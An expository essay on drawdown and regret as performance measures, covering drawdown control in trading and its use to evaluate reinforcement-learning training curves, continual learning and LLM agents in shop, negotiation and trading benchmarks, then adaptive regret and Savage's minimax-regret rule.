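Hsieh and Barmish saw this lock-out in a test on Tesla shares. They set the controller using 60 daily returns from early 2014, with a drawdown limit of 5%, and then ran it on the next 60. When the account reached the limit, the controller sold everything, much as a stop-loss order would. It turned $10,000 into about $10,050 with a drawdown of 5%, while holding the shares gave about $11,360 with a drawdown of 22.5%. The controller worked as designed, but its regret against holding the shares was about $1,310, none of which appears in its drawdown.

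Hsieh (2023), in *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading*, proposed a way out. When the drawdown comes within a small distance of the limit, the investor resets it to zero, as though the current value were a new peak, and carries on with smaller holdings than before. Hsieh tested this from January 2020 to September 2022 on a world share fund with a 10% limit and on Bitcoin with a 20% limit:

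| | Share fund: return | Share fund: maximum drawdown | Bitcoin: return | Bitcoin: maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 10.64% | 34.24% | 170.43% | 72.12% |
| Limit without restart | −8.42% | 10.00% | 17.41% | 20.00% |
| Limit with restart | 20.97% | 10.00% | 101.82% | 20.18% |

The restarts earned much more than the plain rule in both cases, and in the Bitcoin test they still did better with a trading cost of 0.1%. But they broke the 20% limit by 0.18 points, and in principle they could break it by far more. An investor with a peak of 120 who restarts at 98 has a new floor of 78.4, which is nearly 35% below the real peak, and there may be further restarts after that. The test period also favored restarting because it included the crash of early 2020 and the recovery that followed. In a market that kept falling, each restart would have led to another loss.

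A restart means ignoring the old peak. That may be sensible, particularly if the peak is no longer useful to the investor, but the rule then no longer controls the drawdown that clients see.

### Why a constant fraction does so badly

An investor could also try to keep within the limit by always having the same fraction of the account in risky assets. *On Control of Drawdown* shows how small that fraction has to be. Over $N$ steps, the limit is certain to hold if and only if the worst one-step loss, as a share of the account, is at most

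$$1 - (1-d)^{1/N} .$$

The reason is that a constant fraction makes no adjustment after a loss, so it has to survive the worst possible return at every step in a row. With a 20% limit and an asset that can lose 20% in a day, the numbers are:

| Trading days | Largest permitted daily loss, as a share of the account | Fraction of the account in the asset |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.06% | 5.3% |
| 63 | 0.35% | 1.8% |
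| 252 | 0.089% | 0.44% |

For a year of trading, an account of 120 could hold about 0.53 in the asset. The cushion rule would allow all 120 in the asset on the first day, because it can cut the holding later.

Hsieh compared the two approaches using daily returns from January 2015 to July 2026 on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and TLT, a fund of long-term US government bonds. The simulation drew days at random, with replacement, from 2,910 days of joint returns and charged a small trading cost. For each horizon in the table above and each limit from 0% to 60% in five-point steps, Hsieh found the best constant fractions and the best cushion-based policy. Both held nothing at a limit of zero, and the cushion-based policy had the higher expected return at every limit above that.

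The paper also proves that, if returns are independent, the best cushion-based policy has at least as high an expected return as any constant fraction under the same limit. With at least two steps, its expected return is strictly higher whenever the constant fraction has a positive expected return after costs. The best safe policy does at least as well because any constant fraction that satisfies the limit is itself a safe policy. It does strictly better by using the part of the cushion that the constant fraction leaves unused at the last step.

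This result is convincing about guarantees, but less so about ordinary investing. In the simulation, the chance of drawing the single worst day 252 times in a row is about 1 in $10^{873}$. An investor who would accept even a tiny probability of breaking the limit could use a much larger constant fraction, and the gap between the two approaches would presumably shrink. The guarantee also depends on the list of possible returns including the worst day that can occur. Every simulated day came from the same 2,910 days that defined the worst case, so the simulation could not test what happens when a real day is worse.

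### What both procedures need

Both procedures require a value that is observable at every step. The linear program uses the full record of each investment, and the cushion rule uses the current value and the peak before each trade. If the investor checks only once a week, the worst one-step loss must cover the largest loss possible in a week, so the permitted holdings are smaller.

They also need somewhere safe to put the money. The cushion rule works because the investor can move into cash, which holds their wealth constant. The futures study didn't allow this. Every market had to have a weight of at least 0.2, and the program had no solution once the maximum drawdown limit was much tighter than 4%. An agent halfway through a task may be in a similar position if stopping has its own downsides.

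Holdings must also be divisible. An investor who may hold at most 70 of an asset that comes only in units of 100 must hold none of it. Similarly, an agent deciding whether to send an email can only send it or not.

The investor must know something about future returns. The linear program relies on past or simulated returns being a fair guide to them, and the cushion rule depends on an assumed worst case. If the actual loss is larger than that, the portfolio can breach the drawdown limit in a single step. For example, if the asset in the example can lose 30%, a portfolio with 70 invested in it could fall from 110 to 89, a drawdown of almost 26% from its earlier peak.

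Finally, the investor's choices must not change the returns. Hsieh and Barmish treat prices as given and assume that the trader can always buy or sell at the going price. The linear program depends on this even more heavily, because it uses historical prices to calculate what thousands of portfolios that nobody held would have earned. This is a reasonable approximation for one small trader, but less so if many people follow the same rule. Grossman and Zhou suspected that investors reluctant to take more risk at a peak might make it harder for the market to pass its old high.

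## Scoring AI agents that keep an account or a running score

Drawdown is easiest to apply to an AI system when the task already produces a number that someone records at every step. An agent that runs a simulated shop has a bank balance, and a learning algorithm has test results that usually improve during training. Researchers have computed drawdown in both settings, and some of their results show that an agent can keep its drawdown low and still miss most of the available profit.

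### Falls during training

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) borrowed the drawdown measure from Chekhlov and colleagues' work on portfolios. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves a policy by trial and error, using the rewards the policy earns. Developers usually test the policy at intervals during training, and the results form a training curve. The curve can be jagged because the algorithm sometimes loses a skill it had already learned.

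The value path is the policy's performance at each test, not a running total of rewards, so drawdown is the gap between the best performance so far and the current performance. Chan and colleagues average the worst share of these gaps within each training run, which is the conditional drawdown of a single path, and call the result long-term risk across time. They divide it by the algorithm's typical range of scores so that algorithms with higher scores don't automatically get larger drawdowns. A companion short-term measure averages the worst changes from one test to the next. A policy that loses 1 point at each of 30 successive tests has a worst short-term drop of 1 point and a drawdown of 30 points.

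The portfolio analogy works fairly well for training curves. A developer who saved a copy of the policy at its peak can go back to it, much as an investor can sell at the top. However, Chan and colleagues point out that an unstable algorithm needs more frequent saving and testing to catch its peak, which can be expensive.

Chan and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the first, five algorithms (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) learned to move simulated bodies, such as a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". The paper mentions seven of these environments but lists six. They trained each algorithm 30 times per environment, for two million steps each time, and tested it every 1,000 steps. The second set used existing records of four algorithms (DQN, C51, IQN and a version of Rainbow) learning 60 Atari games, with five runs per game and a test about every million frames. They ranked the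 algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks.

Median performance alone was not enough to identify the most stable algorithm. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance on the simulated bodies and were about equally good, but SAC did better on every measure of reliability during training, including drawdown. That advantage didn't carry over to the final policies, which were relatively unreliable for both algorithms when the researchers ran them repeatedly after training. On the Atari games, Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

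### How often to test

Chan and colleagues warn that drawdown is the only one of their measures biased by how often agents are tested. They recommend comparing drawdowns only when the testing frequency is the same.

Part of the reason is that a sparse record can miss a peak or a trough. Noise also affects the score. Suppose a policy never changes, and its test results vary independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The best result so far tends to rise as lucky tests accumulate. If the results follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best result and the latest one is about 15 after 10 tests, 25 after 100 and 32 after 1,000, even though the policy has lost no skill. Chan and colleagues don't compare drawdowns between the runs with simulated bodies and the Atari runs. Doing so would make no sense, because the first set had about 2,000 tests per run and the second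 about 200.

Their short-term measure may have a similar problem. They divide each change by the time between tests, and expect this to remove the effect of how often they test. But they also find that their Atari training curves behave roughly like a sum of random shocks. If those shocks are independent, the typical change grows only with the square root of the time between tests, so testing four times as often would about double the measure.

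An evaluator could reduce the noise by running each test for longer. This would make the recorded peak closer to the policy's true best, although it would cost more and could hide a brief failure between tests.

### Forgetting

Researchers in continual learning, where a model learns several tasks one after another, use a close relative of drawdown. Chaudhry and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define how much a model has forgotten about an earlier task as its best past accuracy on that task minus its current accuracy. If $a_{l,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after the model has finished learning task $l$, then the forgetting of task $j$ after task $k$ is

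$$f_j^k = \max_{l \in \{1,\dots,k-1\}} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j} .$$

A model whose best earlier accuracy on the first task was 90%, and whose accuracy on that task is 70% after learning the third, has forgotten 20 percentage points. The model's overall forgetting score is the average over all the earlier tasks. Unlike drawdown, forgetting is negative when the model has just reached a new best on an old task, because the maximum leaves out the current accuracy.

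A model that never learns anything new has little to forget, just as an idle account has no drawdown. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure "intransigence", which is how far a model's accuracy on a new task falls below that of a reference model trained on the data from all tasks so far. Intransigence is a form of regret because it compares the model with a baseline, while forgetting compares the model with its own past. A model has to do well on both to show that it can learn without losing what it knew.

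The past peak is also harder to keep here than in ordinary training. Restoring the version that was best at the first task would bring back the old skill but lose everything the model had learned since. The model may have reached its best accuracy on different tasks at different times, in which case no single version had them all.

### A year of running online shops

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run up to four online shops. The agent looks for products, bargains with suppliers, sets prices and ships orders. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Money from a sale is held in escrow for nine days and then moves to a platform wallet, and the agent must withdraw it before using it to pay bills. A run ends in bankruptcy if the bank balance is negative ten mornings in a row. Eighteen language models each attempted the year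 five times, and 10 of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Fan and colleagues rank the models mainly by total assets at the end of the year. For their separate solvency ranking, they use a version of maximum drawdown. If $A_d$ is the agent's total assets on the morning of day $d$, the score for a run is

$$\frac{\max_d \left( \max_{d' \le d} A_{d'} - A_d \right)}{\max_d A_d} .$$

Each run's result is its ordinary maximum drawdown in yuan divided by the highest assets of the run. The division adjusts for size, because a business ten times as large has falls ten times as large for the same discipline. A model's score is the average over its five runs, and lower is better.

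The ratio goes above 1 when an agent's total assets fall by more than their highest value, which requires the agent to go into debt. If an agent starts with ¥100,000, never gets above that and ends up owing ¥10,000, its assets have fallen by ¥110,000 and its ratio is 1.1. The ratio went above 1 in 6 of the 90 runs. Two of these were GPT-5.5 runs that ended on day 17, about ¥10,500 in debt, without selling anything.

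The peak in the denominator can also come after the fall. A business that drops from ¥100,000 to ¥50,000 and then grows to ¥500,000 has a ratio of only 0.1, although its ordinary percentage drawdown is 50%. The ratio is never larger than the ordinary figure, and strong growth later in the year makes an early fall look small. This probably happened often, since cash was at its lowest in January in 49 of the 90 runs. The effect also gives profitable agents an advantage in the solvency ranking.

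Even so, the two rankings often differ:

| Model | Mean final assets | Rank by assets | Mean ratio of fall to peak | Rank by ratio | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 1 | 0.278 | 9 | 0 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 2 | 0.141 | 3 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 3 | 0.591 | 16 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 4 | 0.130 | 2 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM 5.2 (high) | ¥301,000 | 6 | 0.127 | 1 | 0 of 5 |
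| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | ¥190,000 | 11 | 0.166 | 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ¥130,000 | 14 | 0.688 | 17 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 18 | 0.979 | 18 | 4 of 5 |

Across all 18 models, the rank correlation is about 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. GPT-5.5 has the largest gap between its two ranks. Its averages imply that its three surviving runs ended with about ¥1.18 million each and a ratio of about 0.25, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol's mean ratio. GPT-5.5 either did very well or failed within three weeks, so neither average describes a typical run.

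The five models with an average ratio above one half include all four that ever went bankrupt. This is weaker evidence for the measure than it seems, because the averages include the bankrupt runs, in which the agent lost nearly everything by definition. A better test would be whether agents with large drawdowns early in the year are more likely to go bankrupt later.

#### What the account leaves out

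Total assets here include the bank balance, the wallet and the money in escrow, but not unsold stock. An agent that starts with ¥100,000 and spends ¥60,000 on stock immediately has a drawdown of ¥60,000, even if the purchase was good. Fan and colleagues follow one 40-unit order that cost ¥2,447 and brought in its first cash on day 16. For a couple of weeks, an agent that sensibly stocks up before a big promotion has the same drawdown as one that wasted the same amount.

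Valuing stock this way has some justification. An agent that has to get rid of its stock quickly recovers only 10% of what it paid, and one bankrupt Qwen3.5-Plus run had spent about three fifths of its starting money on goods that it mostly failed to sell. But this choice makes drawdown partly a measure of how much an agent invests. It would be worth computing the ratio again with stock valued at cost, to distinguish falls caused by losses from those caused by purchases.

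An agent that opened no shops all year would presumably keep its ¥100,000 and have a ratio of zero. It would rank first for solvency and finish with more money than three of the 18 models.

Cautious agents did well on the ratio too. Three models never let their bank balance fall below ¥15,000 in any run. They came first, fourth and sixth by the ratio, but sixth, eleventh and tenth by final assets. The two biggest earners kept the smallest cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. Every model faced the same simulated market, so a good enough agent could have made the ¥1.43 million that GPT-5.6 Sol made on average. GLM 5.2 (high), which ranked first on solvency, ended more than ¥1.1 million short of that, a gap that its low drawdown does not reflect.

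#### How precise the ranking is

Five runs per model are too few to separate close scores. GLM 5.2 (high) and Claude Opus 4.8 have ratios of 0.127 and 0.130, with standard deviations of about 0.05 between runs, so they are effectively tied. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a ratio of 0.450 with a standard deviation of 0.309.

The benchmark also has a small example of the recording problem that Chan and colleagues warned about. Its software keeps two histories of total assets, which differ when several days pass at once. Fan and colleagues took the fall from the first and the peak from the second, but the two histories agree in only 41 of the 90 runs. When they recalculated the fall from the second history, the figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 0.450 to 0.502. The order of the models hardly changed, but that model's result would have changed under a pass mark of 0.5.

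### Bargaining with rent to pay

E-Commerce Bench has no figure for how much an agent could have earned over the whole year. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both missed profit and drawdown. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, an agent bargains over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The evaluator sets the other side's secret limit and so knows the best deal available.

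One version of the test consists of 192 separate deals. For the deals in which a profit was possible, Zhang and colleagues add up what the agent earned ($\Pi_i$) and the most it could have earned ($\Pi_i^*$), and define

$$\text{Regret} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \Pi_i}{\sum_i \Pi_i^*} .$$

An agent that makes $70 when it could have made $100 has a regret of 30%.

Another version links 50 deals into one session. The agent starts with $100 and pays $8 for every deal it enters plus $1 for each round of bargaining, or about $11 per deal. The session ends early if the agent's cash drops below zero. Each model played four sessions, and the researchers recorded its final balance, whether it survived and its maximum drawdown.

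The paper defines that drawdown in two ways. The formula measures the largest fall below the starting $100, while the description of the results refers to the worst fall from a peak. An account that goes from $100 to $400 and then to $150 has a drawdown of zero by the first definition and $250 by the second. The published figures fit only the second. GPT-4o-mini's drawdown averaged $119 over four sessions, two of which survived. By the first definition, a surviving session's drawdown can't exceed $100, so the two bankrupt sessions would have had to end at about −$38 or lower on average. The final balances would then have varied far more than the published standard error allows.

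Only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, have figures for both regret and drawdown. For a wider comparison, the middle column below uses the benchmark's main test, in which each agent took part in 1,800 separate negotiations. The column shows the share of the available bargaining range that the agent failed to capture when a deal was possible.

| Agent | Regret, 192 deals | Bargaining range missed, main test | Maximum drawdown, 50 linked deals |
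|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.3% | 30.6% | $37.19 |
| GLM 5.1 | not reported | 31.4% | $28.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | not reported | 36.0% | $29.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 36.1% | $28.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 39.4% | $35.33 |
| Grok 4.20 | not reported | 39.9% | $64.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.7% | 81.1% | $119.24 |
| Simple rule (concede 30% each time) | 49.8% | 61.3% | not reported |

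Regret and drawdown put the two models in the same order, which would happen half the time by chance. With the middle column, the rank correlation over seven models is about 0.6, but this is entirely due to Grok 4.20 and GPT-4o-mini, which come last on both measures. Among the other five, the two measures show no sign of agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the least and had the largest drawdown of the five.

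The five best models' drawdowns differ by less than $9 and come from four sessions each, and much of each drawdown may have little to do with skill. In a third of the main test's negotiations, no profitable deal exists and the agent should walk away. If the linked sessions have a similar mix, an agent will sometimes meet three such cases in a row and lose around $33 in running costs without making a mistake. That loss is about as large as the five models' drawdowns.

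One useful effect of the running costs is that an idle agent can't get a good score. An agent that gave up on every deal in the first round would pay at least $9 each time. Without the small payoffs the benchmark attaches to walking away, it would run out of money by the twelfth deal. Its missed opportunities would show up as a drawdown of more than $100. In an earlier version with $50,000 of starting cash and no running costs, every agent survived, and Zhang and colleagues found that the linked sessions added little to the results for separate deals. A designer can therefore make drawdown respond to inaction by charging running costs, but the size of those costs then determines how much inaction counts.

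GPT-4o-mini walked away from too many deals and accepted too many bad ones. It walked away from 66% of the 192 deals, while every other agent walked away from 33% to 35%. About a third of the deals it accepted still lost money. It earned less than each of three simple rules that concede a fixed fraction at every step.

### Trading strategies that were both timid and reckless

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, found a similar combination in trading. They tested two published strategies, FinMem and FinAgent, in which a language model reads prices and financial news and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. Earlier tests of such strategies had often covered less than a year and fewer than ten stocks, many of them well-known stocks that had performed well. Li and colleagues used data from 2000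 to 2024 and included companies that had since been delisted.

They first repeated a test of FinMem on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. FinMem originally gained 61.8% with a maximum drawdown of 10.8%. In the repeat, it gained 19.9% with a drawdown of 30.1% using GPT-4o-mini, and 5.3% with a drawdown of 36.4% using GPT-4o. Both results were still better than holding the shares, which lost 20.5% with a drawdown of 52.7%. But the maximum drawdown roughly tripled when others ran the same test, so it is not a dependable property of the strategy.

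The broader tests applied each strategy to stocks chosen by a fixed procedure. The table gives average yearly returns and maximum drawdowns for two of these procedures. ARIMA is a standard statistical method for forecasting from past values.

| Strategy | Random stocks: return | Random stocks: drawdown | Recent winners: return | Recent winners: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 35.1% | 9.9% | 32.6% |
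| ARIMA | 6.9% | 21.7% | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| FinMem | −0.1% | 24.2% | 3.6% | 23.3% |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 28.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |

An investor who looked only at drawdown would prefer FinMem to buying and holding on both sets of stocks, and would have given up more than six percentage points of return a year. Getting the smaller drawdown did not require giving up that much return, since ARIMA had higher returns and smaller drawdowns than FinMem on both sets. FinAgent did better, and had the highest return of the four on recent winners.

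Each strategy traded each stock separately, and these drawdowns are averages across the stocks. A portfolio of the same stocks would usually have had a smaller drawdown. The figures are useful for comparing the strategies, but they don't show the drawdown of a diversified account.

Li and colleagues found that the language-model strategies they tested were too conservative in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. Suppose a stock goes from 100 to 200 and back to 100. A trader who starts with 100 and keeps half of it in cash during the rise gets to 150. If the trader then puts everything into the stock just before it falls, the account drops to 75. Its percentage drawdown is 50%, the same as the stock's, but it ends 25 behind someone who held the stock throughout.

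Developers have since released successors to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the leading models in the shop and bargaining tests, so the rankings are a poor guide to current agents. Those agents may trade and bargain much better.

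## Measuring the worst missed opportunity against a baseline

The drawdown formula can measure missed opportunities if applied to the agent's lead over a baseline, which is the agent's running total minus the baseline's. The lead falls whenever the baseline earns more than the agent, even if the agent loses nothing.

### The drawdown of a lead

Suppose an agent earns 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 points over six steps, while a baseline earns 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0:

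| Step | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's points | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline's points | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Highest lead so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drawdown of the lead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The agent and the baseline both finish with 3 points, so the agent's total regret is 0. The agent's own total never falls, so its ordinary drawdown is also 0. But during steps 3 to 5 the baseline earns 3 points and the agent earns none, so the agent's lead drops from 2 to −1. The maximum drawdown of the lead is 3, which is the agent's regret over those steps.

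The two numbers agree for any record. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the points that the agent and the baseline earn at step $i$, and let $G_t$ be the lead after step $t$, with $G_0 = 0$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{0 \le t \le T}\Big(\max_{0 \le s \le t} G_s - G_t\Big) &= \max_{0 \le s \le t \le T}\,(G_s - G_t) \\
&= \max_{0 \le s \le t \le T}\ \sum_{i=s+1}^{t} (b_i - a_i).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first expression is the maximum drawdown of the lead. The sum in the last expression is interval regret, which is regret counted only from step $s+1$ to step $t$. The maximum drawdown of the lead is therefore the largest interval regret, or zero if the baseline never gains on the agent. The record must include the starting lead of zero, because otherwise the calculation misses every interval that begins at step 1.

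The last line is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. The link to drawdown follows directly from the definitions, so others may well have noticed it. *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026) uses the word "drawdown" in a proof about regret, but for a limit on how far a running total may fall below its starting point, not below its peak. Nobody seems to have proposed drawdown as a general objective for AI systems, so this use has no track record and the case for it rests on the derivation.

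Ordinary drawdown is the special case in which the baseline earns nothing at every step. The idle account in the first section had a perfect score because it matched that baseline. If the baseline is an index instead, the idle account's lead over the index falls by 100, and an account that copies the index gets the perfect score.

The average and conditional drawdown of a lead also measure regret, because the lead's drawdown at each time is the regret over the worst interval ending at that time. The average drawdown over the six steps above is about 1.3.

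Subtracting the baseline works for agents whose points add up, but less well for an account that compounds. In the first section's example, an account went 100, 200, 150 while the index went 100, 110, 120. The account's lead over the index was 0, 90, 30, so the largest interval regret is 60. But if the owner had moved all 200 into the index at the peak, they would have ended with about 218, which is 68 more than the 150 they got. Dividing the account by the index gives 1, 1.82, 1.25. The percentage drawdown of that ratio is 31%, which is the share of the 218 that the owner missed.

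This account is also worth more than the index at both later times, yet an index fund would have an interval regret of zero. So the drawdown of a lead, like ordinary drawdown, can penalise an agent for having been further ahead. An evaluator who reports the drawdown of a lead should also report total regret.

### The best fixed choice on every interval

A comparison with a single baseline leaves out any opportunity that the baseline also missed. An evaluator who has the results of several fixed options can calculate the agent's lead over each one, find the maximum drawdown of each lead, and take the largest. That number is the agent's largest regret on any interval against the best fixed option for that interval.

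In *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Decision Problems* (2007), Hazan and Seshadhri studied this quantity, which they call adaptive regret, for algorithms that learn from one round to the next, with portfolio management as one application. Their later paper, *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (2009), gives an example of an algorithm with low total regret but high adaptive regret. In each round, a learner guesses a number between −1 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from a target. The target is 1 for the first half of the game and −1 for the second half. One standard method guesses the average of all past targets. Over 1,000 rounds, it loses only about 2.5 more than a fixed guess of 0, the best fixed guess for the whole game. But in the second half alone it loses about 1,000, while a fixed guess of −1 would have lost nothing. The average still includes the targets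 from the first half, so it falls only to about 0 by the last round.

Hazan and Seshadhri solve this by starting a new copy of an ordinary learner in every round. Each copy learns only from the round in which it starts and later rounds. The algorithm plays a weighted average of the copies' decisions and gives more weight to copies that do well, so copies started after a change soon outweigh the older ones.

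Running every copy forever would be too slow, so the algorithm discards most of them on a schedule. How long a copy lasts depends on how many times its starting round can be divided evenly by two. The copy from round 13 lasts 5 rounds, the one from round 12 lasts 17, and the one from round 16 lasts 65. The number of running copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but every interval has a surviving copy that started in its first half. For a class of curved losses that includes the usual one for portfolio growth, adaptive regret grows no faster than the square of that logarithm.

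They tested the method on 1,000 trading days, using random groups of 5 to 25 stocks drawn from 50 in the S&P 500. It raised the annual yield by one to two percentage points compared with the same learner without restarts. They reported yields but not results for the worst intervals, so the test doesn't show how much the method reduced the quantity it was designed to control.

#### Short intervals

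A single maximum over all intervals can be uninformative about short ones. As Orabona explains, no algorithm can guarantee adaptive regret that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds when losses need not be curved. For a million rounds, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, regret on an interval of 500 rounds can't exceed 500, so a guarantee of 1,000 doesn't limit how badly the agent can do there. *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019) notes that a much simpler method, gradient descent with a constant step size, achieves the same rate.

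*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) therefore sets a separate standard for each length of interval. Its algorithm has to do nearly as well on every interval as an algorithm run only on that interval. Running one copy of a learner for each possible interval would take about 500,000 copies for 1,000 rounds, so the algorithm uses only blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, with a fresh copy at the start of each block. These blocks are enough because a small number of them can make up any interval. At round 1,000 only ten copies are running. In each round the algorithm picks one copy at random, favouring those that have recently done better than the algorithm as a whole.

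The resulting regret on an interval of $\tau$ rounds is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\tau}\,\log T$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. According to *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020), a 2017 algorithm based on betting improved this to $\sqrt{\tau \log T}$. For a million rounds, that reduces the logarithmic factor from about 14 to about 4. More recently, *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) gives bounds that depend on how much the losses vary, and *Parameter-Free Interval-Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) allows for noise with occasional extreme values.

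These guarantees describe how regret grows in very long runs. Even with only two options, the constants in Daniely and colleagues' theorem are so large that the bound exceeds the length of any interval shorter than about 250,000 rounds. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an agent that finishes its task in a few hundred steps.

The algorithms also need results from options they didn't choose. Daniely and colleagues prove that no algorithm can meet their standard if it receives only the result of its own choice, because it would have to use rounds trying a neglected option to detect that the option has improved. *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (2024) shows that two results per round are enough. An evaluator has a similar problem when nobody has recorded what the baseline would have earned.

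#### Many small misses

The largest interval regret is a maximum, so it doesn't measure how often an agent misses out. An agent could fall 3 points behind the best option and catch up a hundred times, and its score would still be 3. If the baseline may switch options $k$ times, the agent's total regret can be as much as $k+1$ times its largest interval regret.

Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) prove in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* that an agent can have the lowest achievable regret on every interval and still do worse than possible against a baseline that keeps changing. Their counterexamples use a baseline that moves gradually. Dividing its path into many short intervals lets the small regrets allowed on each add up, while using fewer, longer intervals leaves no fixed choice that stays close to the baseline. Earlier researchers had shown that the lowest achievable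 regret on every interval does guarantee the best performance against a changing baseline when a learner divides its bets among a finite list of options. For other problems, Wang and colleagues recover the best rate by running the interval algorithm on a larger set of decisions than the agent may use, then converting its choices into permitted ones.

### One decision and several possible worlds

An agent that makes a single decision has no value path, so it has no drawdown. It can still have regret, and the worst case can be taken over the possible states of the world instead of over intervals. In 1951 Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule now called minimax regret. Under the older maximin rule, the agent chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest.

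Suppose an option called "safe" pays 5 in either of two states, while "bold" pays 0 in the first and 12 in the second:

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Worst payoff | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Bold | 0 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Under maximin, the safe option is better because its worst result is 5, compared with 0 for the bold option. Under minimax regret, the bold option is better because it can fall short of the best available result by at most 5, while the safe option can fall short by 7.

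In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) argues against maximin with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1 whatever its condition. Using it means a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Suppose the owner has a free test that is right 99% of the time. If the ladder is defective, following the test has an expected loss of 1.09, so under maximin the owner should replace the ladder whatever the result. The same is true for any test that sometimes passes a defective ladder. But replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, whereas following the test has an expected regret of at most 0.09. Under a rule that minimises regret, the owner can therefore make use of the test. Maximin has the same fault here as a score that favours an idle agent because its drawdown is low.

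Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, applies minimax regret to a real case with the same structure as safe and bold. Judges in Utah had sentenced 11% of a group of young male offenders to confinement, and 23% of those confined did not reoffend within two years. Of the 89% who were not confined, 41% did not reoffend. Without assumptions about how each group would have fared under the other sentence, the share who did not reoffend could be from 3% to 92% if judges confined everyone, and from 36% to 47% if they confined no one. Maximin selects no confinement, because 36% is better than 3%. Minimax regret selects confinement, because its largest regret is 0.45, against 0.55 for no confinement. The calculation counts only reoffending and leaves out the harm of confinement to the offenders. It also favors confinement largely because so little is known about its effects, and that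 is a poor reason to confine anyone.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each state is. Savage imagined being offered, in the 1950s, an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Almost anyone would have bet against it, but minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to bet, because the regret from a wrong decision is the same either way. Savage thought the rule most defensible when its largest possible regret is small compared with what is at stake in the alternatives.

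### When an unused option changes the choice

Suppose the person choosing between safe and bold learns of a third option that pays 11 in state 1 and 0 in state 2:

| Option | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Bold | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| New option | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The rule now picks safe. It doesn't pick the new option, but adding that option raises the standard in state 1 from 5 to 11, and bold falls far short of that. The recommendation also depends on the menu when random choice is allowed. The rule recommends a mixture of safe and bold when those are the only two options, but once the third is added, it drops safe and recommends a mixture of bold and the new option.

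The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that a reasonable rule should not let an option nobody wants affect the choice among the others, a requirement economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage illustrated the objection with a customer who tells a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that because the rule violates this requirement, no single ranking of the options can represent its choices.

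Savage conceded that the rule can't be selecting the best option, but said nobody had claimed it did. He defended it as a rule of thumb for people who couldn't assign probabilities, and thought it made more sense for groups. If a banquet committee is about to agree on chicken and learns that goose is available, it may reasonably compromise on duck. Manski cites Amartya Sen's later argument, from 1993, that one can't judge a rule by such axioms without looking at the context. Manski himself replies that a violation matters only if it makes people worse off. He adds that when minimax regret has a single answer, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. Ken Binmore, a more recent decision theorist, sides with Chernoff.

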